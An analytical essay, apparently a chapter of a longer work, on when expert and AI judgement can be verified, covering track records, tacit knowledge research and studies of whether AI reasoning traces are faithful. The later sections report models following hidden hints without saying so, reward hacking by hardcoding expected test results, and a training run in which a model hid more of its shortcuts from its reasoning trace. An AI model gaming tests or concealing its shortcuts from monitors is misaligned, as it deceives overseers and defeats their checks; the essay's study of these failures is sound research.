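The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) asked in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* when people should trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied professionals such as fire commanders, whose quick decisions often proved right. They nonetheless agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that some cues reliably indicate what will happen, and the expert needs enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. Chess players and experienced nurses can meet both conditions.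 People who pick individual shares or forecast politics many years ahead generally can't. People can feel certain without having any skill, so an expert's confidence is no guide to whether their intuition is right.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. His predictions were accurate because he was infecting the patients himself, by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between examinations. Feedback could mislead Alice in a milder way if her team worked especially hard to make the assistant's recommendation succeed.

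The same conditions suggest where an AI's judgement is likely to be skilled. A model may have learned from thousands of engineers who saw within minutes whether their code ran, and from thousands of others who recommended a design and left the company before anyone knew how it had worked out. Its advice can sound the same in both cases. To find out whether a particular adviser is skilled, someone still has to record its predictions and score them.

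The scoring method affects what advisers will say. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability that they really believe. Suppose that a colleague thinks there is a 70% chance that the shared service will run for a year without an outage. If Alice penalises him by the gap between his stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), he can expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%. This rule rewards exaggeration. The Brier score, which squares the gap, gives him an expected penalty of 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so he does better to be honest. In general, if he believes p and states q, his expected Brier score is

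(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part doesn't depend on what he states, and the first is smallest when q equals p.

A score means little until there are enough cases behind it. Suppose that Alice can already get advice that is right 80% of the time, and wants to know whether the assistant is right 90% of the time. She will accept a 5% risk of concluding that the assistant is better than 80% when it isn't, and she wants an 80% chance of recognising a 90% adviser. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The usual approximation for the number of cases is

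n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 83

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In practice, she could require at least 73 right answers out of 83. An adviser who is right 80% of the time would reach this about 4% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time would reach it just under 80% of the time. Smaller differences need far more cases: to tell 90% from 88% with the same error rates, she would need about 1,550.

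Alice can easily collect 83 cases if the questions resolve within a day. If each takes five years and the company waits for one result before making the next decision, the test takes 415 years. If the company makes ten such decisions a year without waiting, the test takes a little over thirteen years. By then the assistant's developer will have replaced the model many times, and the old model's record would be weak evidence about its successor. Alice could ask the current model about old decisions whose outcomes she knows, but its training data may contain those outcomes. Even if all 83 decisions were made on the same day, their results might depend on the same few events, such as a change in the price of computing, and would then be much weaker evidence than 83 independent cases.

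Where enough cases exist, track records contradict Liu and colleagues' thesis even on its fairest reading, which is that people can't verify reasoning until it is written down. Liu and colleagues could object, with some justification, that a track record verifies the adviser and not the reasoning. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, Alice has good grounds for accepting the next piece of advice, provided it resembles the earlier cases, but she can't tell whether it is among the 10% that are wrong without examining the reasons.

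### The judgements that are hard to check

Proofs, tests and track records leave much human and AI judgement unchecked. Some judgements are too informal to check this way. For example, nobody has defined what it means for a design to suit a team, and if Alice replaced this with a target she could measure, such as fewer than two outages a year, she would be checking a different claim. Other judgements are about situations too rare to produce a track record. Most companies redesign their database connections only once every few years, so no colleague is likely to build up 83 comparable cases. Still other judgements take so long to resolve that the answer comes too late to be useful.

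Unlike a forecast, a judgement about values can't be checked by waiting. Alice may care most about letting her engineers sleep through the night, while her manager cares most about the monthly bill. They could agree on every forecast about both designs and still choose differently, and no later event would show that either was wrong. A calculation can show which design best fits a given set of priorities, but not which priorities to have.

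Statement (c) involves all of these difficulties, though not in every part. Alice can calculate the number of connections, test how each design behaves under load, and ask the assistant to predict the number of outages so that she can score the prediction later. But she can examine how the advice weighs each consideration for this team only if the assistant, or an engineer who shares its opinion, can explain the reasons for that weighting.

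## How much of expert judgement can be put into words?

Researchers disagree about how fully anyone could explain the weighting behind a judgement like statement (c), the recommendation of a shared connection service. Nonaka thinks experts can put much of what they know into words, while several readers of Polanyi think experts can only show such knowledge in practice. The two sides argued for years mainly from theory and case studies, but researchers have recently begun to measure how much of people's judgement is captured by written criteria.

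### Converting knowledge or showing it

The example that both sides discuss most is a bread machine. In *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, Nonaka and von Krogh (2009) describe how engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita failed to build a machine that kneaded dough well. One of them, Tanaka, worked alongside the master baker at a luxury hotel and described the way the baker handled the dough as a "twisting stretch". Her colleagues then designed a machine that imitated the movement. Nonaka thinks the phrase made part of the baker's tacit knowledge explicit. He places tacit and explicit knowledge on a continuum and does not claim that people can make all tacit knowledge explicit. He and von Krogh accept that people cannot consciously access most details of a bodily skill.

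Ribeiro and Collins (2007), whom Nonaka and von Krogh quote, argue that "there is no 'conversion' from tacit to explicit knowledge in bread-baking machines". The machine makes bread, but they think nobody has put the baker's knowledge into words or into the machine.

The management scholar Haridimos Tsoukas (2003) has a more general objection. He starts from Polanyi's point that people disrupt a skilled action when they turn their full attention to its details, and concludes that a cyclist does not keep her balance by relying on sentences she has yet to write down. Tsoukas thinks people learn such skills by taking part in a practice, guided by others with more experience. Practitioners can still use language to reflect on what they do, draw each other's attention to parts of it, and remind each other of what they already know.

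The two sides are closer than they sound. Both can accept that "twisting stretch" helped the engineers, but they disagree about whether the phrase contains any of the baker's knowledge or only directed the engineers' attention to it. Verification depends on whether a particular reader can learn enough from the words. If a colleague tells Alice that a shared service "takes everything down with it", she can judge how serious that is because she has dealt with failures herself. A new graduate might learn very little from the same sentence.

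Written rules can also leave a lot to judgement even when everyone has the same ones. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who disagreed 60% of the time when applying the same written code to identical conditions. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement but adding rules did not, which fits Tsoukas's view.

### Reasons that did not cause the judgement

Experts may also give reasons that had little to do with their judgement. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews the psychological evidence for this. In one study, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings, chose the best and explained their choice. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one furthest to the right much more often than the one furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had made a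 difference. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgements by working out what would plausibly have caused them, not by observing their own thinking. Such explanations are correct mainly when the real cause is also a plausible one.

A fluent explanation of a judgement may be a new theory about it rather than an account of how the expert reached it, which complicates externalisation. A colleague might tell Alice that he favours a shared service because it is easier to monitor, when he is really influenced by a bad week with the other design ten years ago. His reason could still be good, and Alice can check whether a shared service is easier to monitor without knowing what influenced him. But if his past advice was good because of something he never mentions, his stated reasons won't help her give similar advice or notice when a question is beyond his expertise. The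 same doubt applies to the reasoning text that a model prints.

### Measuring what written criteria capture

Spangher and colleagues collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields and 317 million judgements that people had already made about them, without asking anyone for reasons. About 16 million of the judgements are separately recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and most of the rest are totals of votes and other reactions. The researchers defined 42 prediction tasks, each concerning a gatekeeper's verdict (such as whether a project accepted a proposed code change), a selection by experts (such as prizes for research papers) or a community vote (such as upvotes for short stories).

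For each task, the researchers tried to predict the judgements in three ways:

- Programs measured features of the text. For a code change, one program counted the tests that had failed before the change and passed after it.
- Written criteria were added to the programs, and a language model graded each text against them. One criterion was that a code change should have a single purpose and be easy to review.
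- A model with 8 billion parameters learned directly from the texts and the judgements, without anyone having to say what mattered.

They scored each method by its AUC. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text that people did not prefer, so guessing scores 0.5. For story upvotes, the programs reached 0.609, the programs and criteria together 0.665, and the trained model 0.792. The share of the predictable preference that people can articulate is then

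(AUC with programs and criteria − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of the trained model − 0.5) = 0.165 ÷ 0.292 ≈ 57%

The same calculation for the programs alone gives 37%. The researchers call the difference between 37% and 57% the verifiability gap. It consists of preferences that people can state but no program can check. The other 43% is the articulability gap, which consists of what the trained model learned from examples but the written criteria did not capture.

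The study gives a full set of scores for 28 tasks, from which the following shares can be calculated:

| Field | Articulable share, median task | Lowest and highest task |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 92% | 72–99% |
| Mathematics | 91% | 74–95% |
| Journalism | 88% | 68–95% |
| Law and policy | 86% | 85–88% |
| Humour | 85% | 68–96% |
| Creative writing | 66% | 27–100% |
| Peer review | 61% | 58–64% |

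The paper's introduction puts the articulable share at 85% or more in software, mathematics, journalism and law, but also reports gaps of up to 28% in software and 26% in mathematics. These figures are consistent because the 85% describes the typical task in each field, while the larger gaps come from single tasks. Humour is almost as articulable as law, though the introduction groups it with the less articulable fields while also calling it highly articulable. Programs capture only about 30% of the preference in humour, so people can mostly say what makes a joke work but can't write a program to check it. The 27% in creative writing is for moderators' decisions to remove posts. The researchers pooled four communities for that task, and they warn that this understates what criteria capture within each one.

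### How far to trust the gaps

The researchers tested whether better criteria would close the gaps by searching for more. For story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they project that it would level off at 0.668. Stronger grading models and better-worded criteria helped slightly in the tasks where the researchers tested them. However, no expert wrote criteria for the study. Software assembled them from published guidance and a language model's proposals, and an experienced editor might have thought of something it missed.

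The trained model may also have learned things unrelated to quality, such as a text's length or when it was posted. The researchers tried several corrections for this. The harshest removed everything in the model's predictions that correlated with such features, and the model then beat the written criteria in only three of thirteen tasks. They consider this test too harsh, since a longer story may also be a better one. But for conference paper acceptance, the corrected score of 0.654 was below the criteria's 0.668, so the model's original lead in that task could come largely from irrelevant features. The evidence for a real gap is much stronger for story upvotes, where the corrected score was still 0.737.

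The shares may also be too high, because they are measured against what the trained model could predict, and experts may know much more. For papers submitted to one conference, the average recommendation of half the reviewers predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the trained model. If the reviewers' performance were the denominator, the articulable share for acceptance would fall from 61% to 44%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the reviewers' recommendations help determine the decision.

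What people prefer can also differ from what is correct. On a mathematics question site, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answers askers accepted (an AUC of at most 0.55). Criteria about clear and complete argument predicted acceptance better, with an AUC of about 0.65. This data can show what people in a field reward, but finding out whether they are right to reward it requires another method.

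Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gaps, but they do not claim that the gaps measure tacit knowledge. Two of their findings fit that idea. Gaps tended to be larger in tasks where more people took part in each judgement (a correlation of 0.46). Community votes were the hardest preferences to articulate, and selections by a few experts were the easiest. This is roughly what one would expect if part of the gap were Collins's collective tacit knowledge, although the study does not test for this directly. Two people also read texts that scored much higher with the trained model than on the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, and could name these qualities but found it hard to describe them further.

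The task closest to Alice's (c) is predicting whether a project will accept a change to its code. The criteria captured 72% of what was predictable, the lowest share among the software tasks. Even the trained model's AUC was only 0.692, perhaps because a maintainer's decision depends on plans and priorities that aren't in the text. The advice in (c) depends on similar facts about Alice's team.

### What selecting by written criteria can lose

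More criteria helped predict how people judged existing texts, but they may not help people choose or produce new ones, even if the criteria capture most of a preference. Two texts with the same score count as equally good, however much they differ in qualities that aren't on the checklist. A writer with limited time or space may also improve the listed qualities at the expense of the others, so selecting the highest score tends to favour texts that are weaker in those other qualities. Adding criteria can make this worse if people then rely more heavily on the checklist.

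Spangher and colleagues looked for this effect in pools of answers to the same prompt, most of them written by language models. They ranked each pool twice, once with the trained model and once with the criteria. On average, the trained model's top answer was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top answer was only at about the 60th percentile of the trained model's ranking. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria's top answer was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, while the trained model's was a first-person account with no dialogue. Across the generated stories, the criteria tended to rank stories higher for escalation and payoff, while the trained model tended to rank them higher for rhythm, subtext and voice.

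No person judged these rankings, so they show only that the two methods have a lopsided disagreement. The 60th percentile is also better than a random choice. Other results suggest that the trained model usually predicts what people want better than the criteria do. When the two methods chose different papers as the most cited, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. When they disagreed about which answer to a mathematics question had been accepted, it was right 1.4 times as often.

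A checklist for design proposals could have the same effect at Alice's company. It would probably help her spot a missing backup plan. But if the company chose whichever proposal met the most items, or trained its assistant to meet them, the winning designs could score higher and higher on the checklist while fitting the team less well.

### Guidance written from experts' behaviour

Besides asking experts to explain what they know, researchers can try to infer it from the experts' decisions. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o infer the steps behind experts' decisions from 320 online mathematics lessons that had ended with a pupil's mistake. Each lesson came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply that an expert would have given. The researchers compared the inferred steps with three that an earlier team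 had drawn up from interviews with four expert tutors.

They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and divided them into five groups. Each group saw different guidance, or none, and each person replied to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table gives the average difference between these scores and the scores of experts' replies to the same mistakes, after statistical adjustment.

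| Guidance | People | Experts' lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without any examples | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the examples, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| Steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the examples, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices with the last kind of guidance did about as well as the experts, and significantly better than every other group. Their advantage over the group given the experts' own steps was 0.52 points. This figure averages a 0.82-point difference in caring and a smaller difference in usefulness that was not statistically significant.

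The two sets of steps suggest why. The interviews had produced a scheme for classifying replies: infer the type of error, choose a strategy from a list, and identify the intention behind it. Encouraging the pupil was one option among about ten. GPT-4o wrote eight direct instructions, and the second was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort. About 60% of the replies in that group opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% in the group whose steps GPT-4o had written without examples. A novice can follow that instruction immediately, and a grader looking for caring will notice the acknowledgement.

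The paper's title therefore claims too much. The experiment compared one set of interview results, in a format that novices may have found hard to use, with a set of practical instructions. The experts might have written equally good instructions if asked to advise a beginner. GPT-4o both wrote the best guidance and graded the results, although the pattern was similar when another company's model did the grading. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their ratings correlated more strongly with GPT-4o's for caring (0.79) than for usefulness (0.54). The study did not measure whether any pupil learned more.

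The guidance may work without describing how experts think. "Acknowledge the pupil's effort", for example, can improve a reply whether or not any expert consciously follows that rule. The steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any examples of experts at work were about as helpful as the experts' own. In a related test where GPT-4o wrote the replies, general tips from two university teaching sites scored about as well overall as the steps it had extracted from the lessons, though the tips led to less useful replies.

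This distinction matters for what Cho and colleagues call externalised tacit knowledge. Better replies are evidence that the steps are worth following. Showing that the steps capture the experts' judgement would require testing whether they predict what the experts do in new cases, as Spangher and colleagues did for preferences. For example, an assistant could study a hundred of the company's past design decisions and write down the rules that its best engineers seem to follow. Alice could examine those rules, but they would remain the assistant's theory about her colleagues until she tested them on decisions it had not seen.

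### Teaching a judgement without stating it

People can also learn a judgement that nobody has put into words, even from a machine. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal states for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

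The search compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines from the same position. After each move t, AlphaZero's internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be written z⁺ₜ for the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for an inferior one. The researchers represented a concept as another list of numbers, v, and looked for the simplest v that consistently scored the preferred line at least as high:

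minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and keeping it small makes most of those numbers zero. For concepts that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers then tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions, and this step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They discarded 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described them too well.

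Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, then saw AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing the calculations and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts and did worse on two.

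The evidence is suggestive at best. Four grandmasters took part, no comparison group studied unrelated positions, and a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Their earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then played something else.

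The grandmasters never received a name or description for any concept. The researchers doubt their own ability to write an adequate one, and describe one concept only as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". In one example, most players would continue an attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. If the grandmasters did learn such ideas, they learned them from a stronger player's worked examples, which is much closer to Tsoukas's account than to Nonaka's.

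They could also trust AlphaZero as a teacher, because its results show that it plays chess better than they do and they could play out any line they doubted. Alice's assistant could show her twenty cases in which it would recommend a shared service, and she might well come to share its judgement. But without a record of how those cases turned out, she could not tell whether that judgement was sound or a prejudice.

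### Unwritten and unsayable

Liu and colleagues give a rough estimate that organisations document only 5–20% of what they know. The estimate covers how much people have written down, not how much they could, so it doesn't show how much of expert judgement is tacit. A company might document 10% of its knowledge because its engineers are too busy to write more, or because most of its work relies on skills that are hard to put into words, like kneading dough.

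Spangher and colleagues measured the share of a predictable preference that criteria can capture after a long search, whether or not anyone in the field had written those criteria down before. The shares ranged from 61% in peer review to 92% in software. They don't contradict the estimate that 80–95% of knowledge is undocumented, because the two figures measure different things and can't be converted into each other. Together they make it unwise to assume that undocumented knowledge can't be put into words.

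Cowan, David and Foray argued that people leave much of expert judgement unwritten because of the cost of writing it down, and that cost is falling. Getting the steps from expert tutors required interviews with four of them, while GPT-4o wrote its own version from existing records. Much of what lies behind (c) may also be unwritten because of the cost. Alice's colleagues could probably tell her how often they change their programs, who would answer the phone at night, and what went wrong the last time they relied on a shared service. They would find it harder to say how much each of these should count.

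## Do written steps let people catch an AI's errors?

Alice's colleagues might struggle to say how they weigh their reasons, but the assistant will produce an explanation whenever she asks for one. Many models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, in what researchers call a reasoning trace. The trace might show Alice what led the model to its answer, in which case it is faithful. It might also contain an argument in which she can find mistakes, whether or not the model relied on that argument.

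A person checking an AI's written steps may see only a summary of them. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has kept the raw traces of its reasoning models private since 2024, and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Independent researchers therefore mostly test open models, whose full traces anyone can read.

### How researchers test faithfulness

The simplest test is to plant a hint. Suppose the assistant recommends adjusting the limit in every program. Alice asks again in a new conversation and adds that a senior colleague prefers a shared service. If the recommendation reliably changes, the colleague's preference made the difference, and a faithful trace would mention it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models often followed a hint such as "An expert thinks the answer is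 B" without mentioning it in their traces.

A planted hint reveals only the influence of that hint. To find out whether the steps themselves matter, researchers change or delete them. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in each step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, which shows whether the model needed the step. They did it again with the numbers in the earlier steps changed too, which shows whether the step could lead to the answer without their support. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

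score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

Suppose the assistant's trace contains the step "6 × 10 = 60" and a researcher changes the 60 to 63. If this lowers the probability of the original answer from 95% to 94% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 31% when they are changed too, the step's score is ½ × (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.05. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it moves the probability by half a percentage point or less on average.

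On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Quanta's statement that 30 to 60% of steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer comes from these figures. Some decorative steps look like self-checks. In one example, the trace contained a correct check, but the model still gave a wrong answer based on the altered numbers.

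Quanta's claim that a model performs almost as well without half of the steps is true only of the half with the lowest scores. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring steps first, accuracy fell quickly. The traces therefore contain some steps that the model uses and others that it mostly ignores. The score may also understate the role of early steps, because the model has to answer straight after the altered step. A result that it would only have needed ten steps later has little chance to affect the answer.

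Du and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the model finish its reasoning. They restarted it 50 times from each point in a trace and counted how often it reached its original answer. They considered a step important if including it clearly changed this share. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, and a reader would have had little reason to treat the two remarks differently. The first, about how it had set up the problem, made no difference. The second, about the coordinates of a point, led it to a wrong sign and raised its chance of reaching its original answer from about 52% to about 94%.

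The same measurements suggest that models often rely on their traces less than it appears. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step in 61% of its responses with reasoning mode on, and in 24% with it off. Its traces were more informative on hard problems, where they nearly always contained at least one step that mattered. This fits earlier work, cited by Du and colleagues, which found traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to get the answer. All of these models are much weaker than the best private models, and outsiders can't repeat the tests on the private ones without the raw traces.

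### What happens when training penalises the trace

Developers train models partly by rewarding success, but a model sometimes earns the reward without doing the task, for example by writing a test's expected result directly into the code. The model's written steps often reveal such shortcuts, so developers may be tempted to penalise it for writing about them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a model increasingly took shortcuts without mentioning them in its traces. A penalty for shortcuts had accidentally also affected what the model wrote there. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned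 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If both measures cover the same shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the traces, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

Nearly two thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in the traces at the end, so a reader would have found most of the cheating. But the traces had become less reliable while looking better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

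Other feedback on traces could plausibly have the same effect. If a developer trained the next model on which traces people at Alice's company had approved or rejected, the model might learn to leave out whatever those people had objected to.

### When faithfulness matters

Even an unfaithful trace can be enough to verify a derivation, because Alice can check the multiplication behind (b) however the assistant arrived at it. If every step follows from earlier steps and from premises she accepts, the model's inner workings can't make the conclusion wrong. Mathematicians could likewise accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude, because Lean had checked every step.

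The reasons for (c), the recommendation of a shared service, are different because they are incomplete. Suppose the assistant writes in its trace that a shared service is easier to monitor, opens fewer connections and keeps the settings in one place. These may all be true, but the other design has advantages too, and the recommendation depends on how the assistant weighed them. Alice might trust this weighting if the assistant had a good record on similar questions, but she would then be trusting whatever process produced the recommendation. If that process mostly responded to a hint that she liked shared services, a hint that she liked the other design could have led the assistant to equally true reasons for that one. Checking the three reasons would show her only that shared services have advantages, which she probably knew already.

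The reasons may still be useful, because she may spot a false premise in one or find another that she had forgotten. She can also weigh them herself, but then the assistant has only supplied material for her judgement.

Alice can run a simple hint test herself. She could ask for a recommendation in several new conversations, hinting in half of them that she prefers a shared service and in the rest that she prefers the other design. If the recommendation follows her hints and the traces never mention them, she has learned that the stated reasons did not decide the recommendation. If the recommendation stays the same, she has ruled out one influence, though there may be many others.

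### Guessing which steps mattered

She is unlikely to learn what influenced the model just by reading carefully. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) used traces that two open models had written for school mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the new version had a different meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the later one. They then gave 80 university graduates the later sentence, four earlier ones and the start of the rewritten version, and asked which of the four had caused the change when deleted.

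The graduates were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none reached 50%. The most popular choice was right on 40% of the questions. Neither a scientific background nor more time per question was associated with better results. Results did differ by model, though. They were right 38% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing.

Levy and colleagues' test measures what prompts a sentence, which can be quite different from what justifies it. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that made the difference was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the more obvious choice, the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint, changed nothing important, presumably because the question also states the length. Someone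 who chose that sentence would have been wrong about what prompted the model but right about what supports the later sentence, and only the support matters for checking a derivation.

AI judges have a similar difficulty. When Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the important steps in a trace, the more capable models beat a simple baseline but scored far below the maximum that the precision of the measurements allowed. Training a model specifically for this task helped considerably on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on those that ended in a right one.

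### Finding mistakes in the steps

People do better when they look for mistakes in the argument itself. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual reasoning and logic problems and present its solutions in six formats. They kept 27 problems that it had solved correctly in every format, and planted a single error in some of the solutions to nine of them. The error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Fifty people, recruited mostly through announcements in university classes, then looked for errors in a mixture of altered and unaltered solutions.

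| Format | Preferred overall | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common of several traces, with the level of agreement | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan first, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

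The plain trace had the best results on both measures, but slightly more people preferred the format that began with a plan. People were poor judges of which format helped them. They most often said the series of smaller problems was best for locating errors. It did well on that measure, but it also led to the most false alarms.

These percentages rest on at most 50 judgements per format, because each person looked for errors in one problem, shown in all six formats. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% match two and five false alarms in 26 correct solutions, and a difference of three could easily be chance. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% of errors located is much less likely to be chance. All the rates may be somewhat too favourable, because anyone who had worked out the problem in one format could use the result in the next. The tests also differed slightly between formats, because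 the researchers planted errors in the factual problems for only two of the six.

The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, whereas the traces of reasoning models often have hundreds. Long traces are also harder to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 25 people rate each of four kinds of trace. Raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 scored about 3.4 out of 5 for how easy they were to follow and understand, compared with more than 4.5 for traces that a program had built from the relevant facts. But when the researchers trained four small models on each kind of trace, the raw traces gave the highest accuracy for three of them. Developers who want accurate models therefore have little reason to favour the traces that people find clearest. The study did not test whether the clearer traces helped people find errors.

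The people in the study by Lim and colleagues could also find each planted error with the information on their screens. A person could find a wrong sum in (b) the same way, but not a poor weighting in (c), so the 95.5% is no reason for confidence about recommendations.

### Checkable steps and unchecked ones

According to Lim and colleagues, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. Someone who takes advice from an AI does best by accepting the good advice and rejecting the bad. An explanation that makes all advice more convincing doesn't help with that, however clear it is. Alice can verify the multiplication in (b) by repeating it. She can't use three true statements in favour of a shared service to verify the recommendation, because they would look the same whether or not it was right.

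People still have to do the checking, and an experiment with 233 participants shows how easily they skip it. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), participants judged whether ten claims were true or false, each combining three smaller facts. They could read extracts from Wikipedia. They first judged each claim without the AI's help, then saw its verdict and could change their minds. The AI was right about seven of the ten claims. One group saw only its verdict on the claim, and a second also saw its verdict on each of the three facts. A third group saw the same verdicts as the second, but had to judge each fact first. A fourth did the same and also had to rate how useful each extract was. The table averages the published results for each claim.

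| Group | Accuracy when the AI was right (7 claims) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (3 claims) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the verdict only | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Also saw the AI's steps | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| Judged each step first | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| Judged each step and rated the extracts | 74% | 32% | 62% |

Showing the steps made people less likely to notice that the AI was wrong. When people had judged a claim correctly and then saw a wrong verdict from the AI, they kept their own answer 73% of the time if they saw only the verdict, but 47% of the time if they also saw the steps. Those who saw the steps could have checked each one against the extracts, but the steps seem mostly to have made the verdict more persuasive.

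Making people work through the steps themselves removed this effect, but they rejected more of the AI's correct verdicts. On the three claims where the AI was misleading, people who worked through the steps did better than people shown only the verdict on two and much worse on the third, so the two groups were equal on average. He and colleagues still write that working through the steps can do better than seeing the verdict alone when the AI is misleading. Rating the extracts as well was mentally demanding and led to the lowest overall accuracy. Among people who had to judge the steps, the half who judged them more accurately got 70% of the claims right, compared with 58% for the other half. Careful attention to the steps may have helped them, but people who are good at judging small facts are probably also good at judging larger claims.

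The experiment used GPT-3.5 and an even weaker model, and its three misleading claims are too few to show how people would handle other errors. Still, the group that saw only the AI's verdict did about as well as the AI on its own (70%), and the other three groups did worse.

### Reasoning that leaves something out

A trace without mistakes can also lead to a bad decision if the model didn't know an important fact. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people playing hiring managers. For each candidate, participants saw ratings for education and experience, made an initial decision, received a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and made a final decision. From the 21st candidate on, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which had more weight than either of the others in the formula that determined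 who was worth hiring. The researchers told them that the AI could not see this rating.

People's final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw none of its reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a short version, and 81.7% when they saw a long one. The reasoning contained no information about personality fit, so it gave people no reason to trust the AI more on that point. Neither hiding the recommendation until after the first decision nor shortening the reasoning prevented the increase in agreement.

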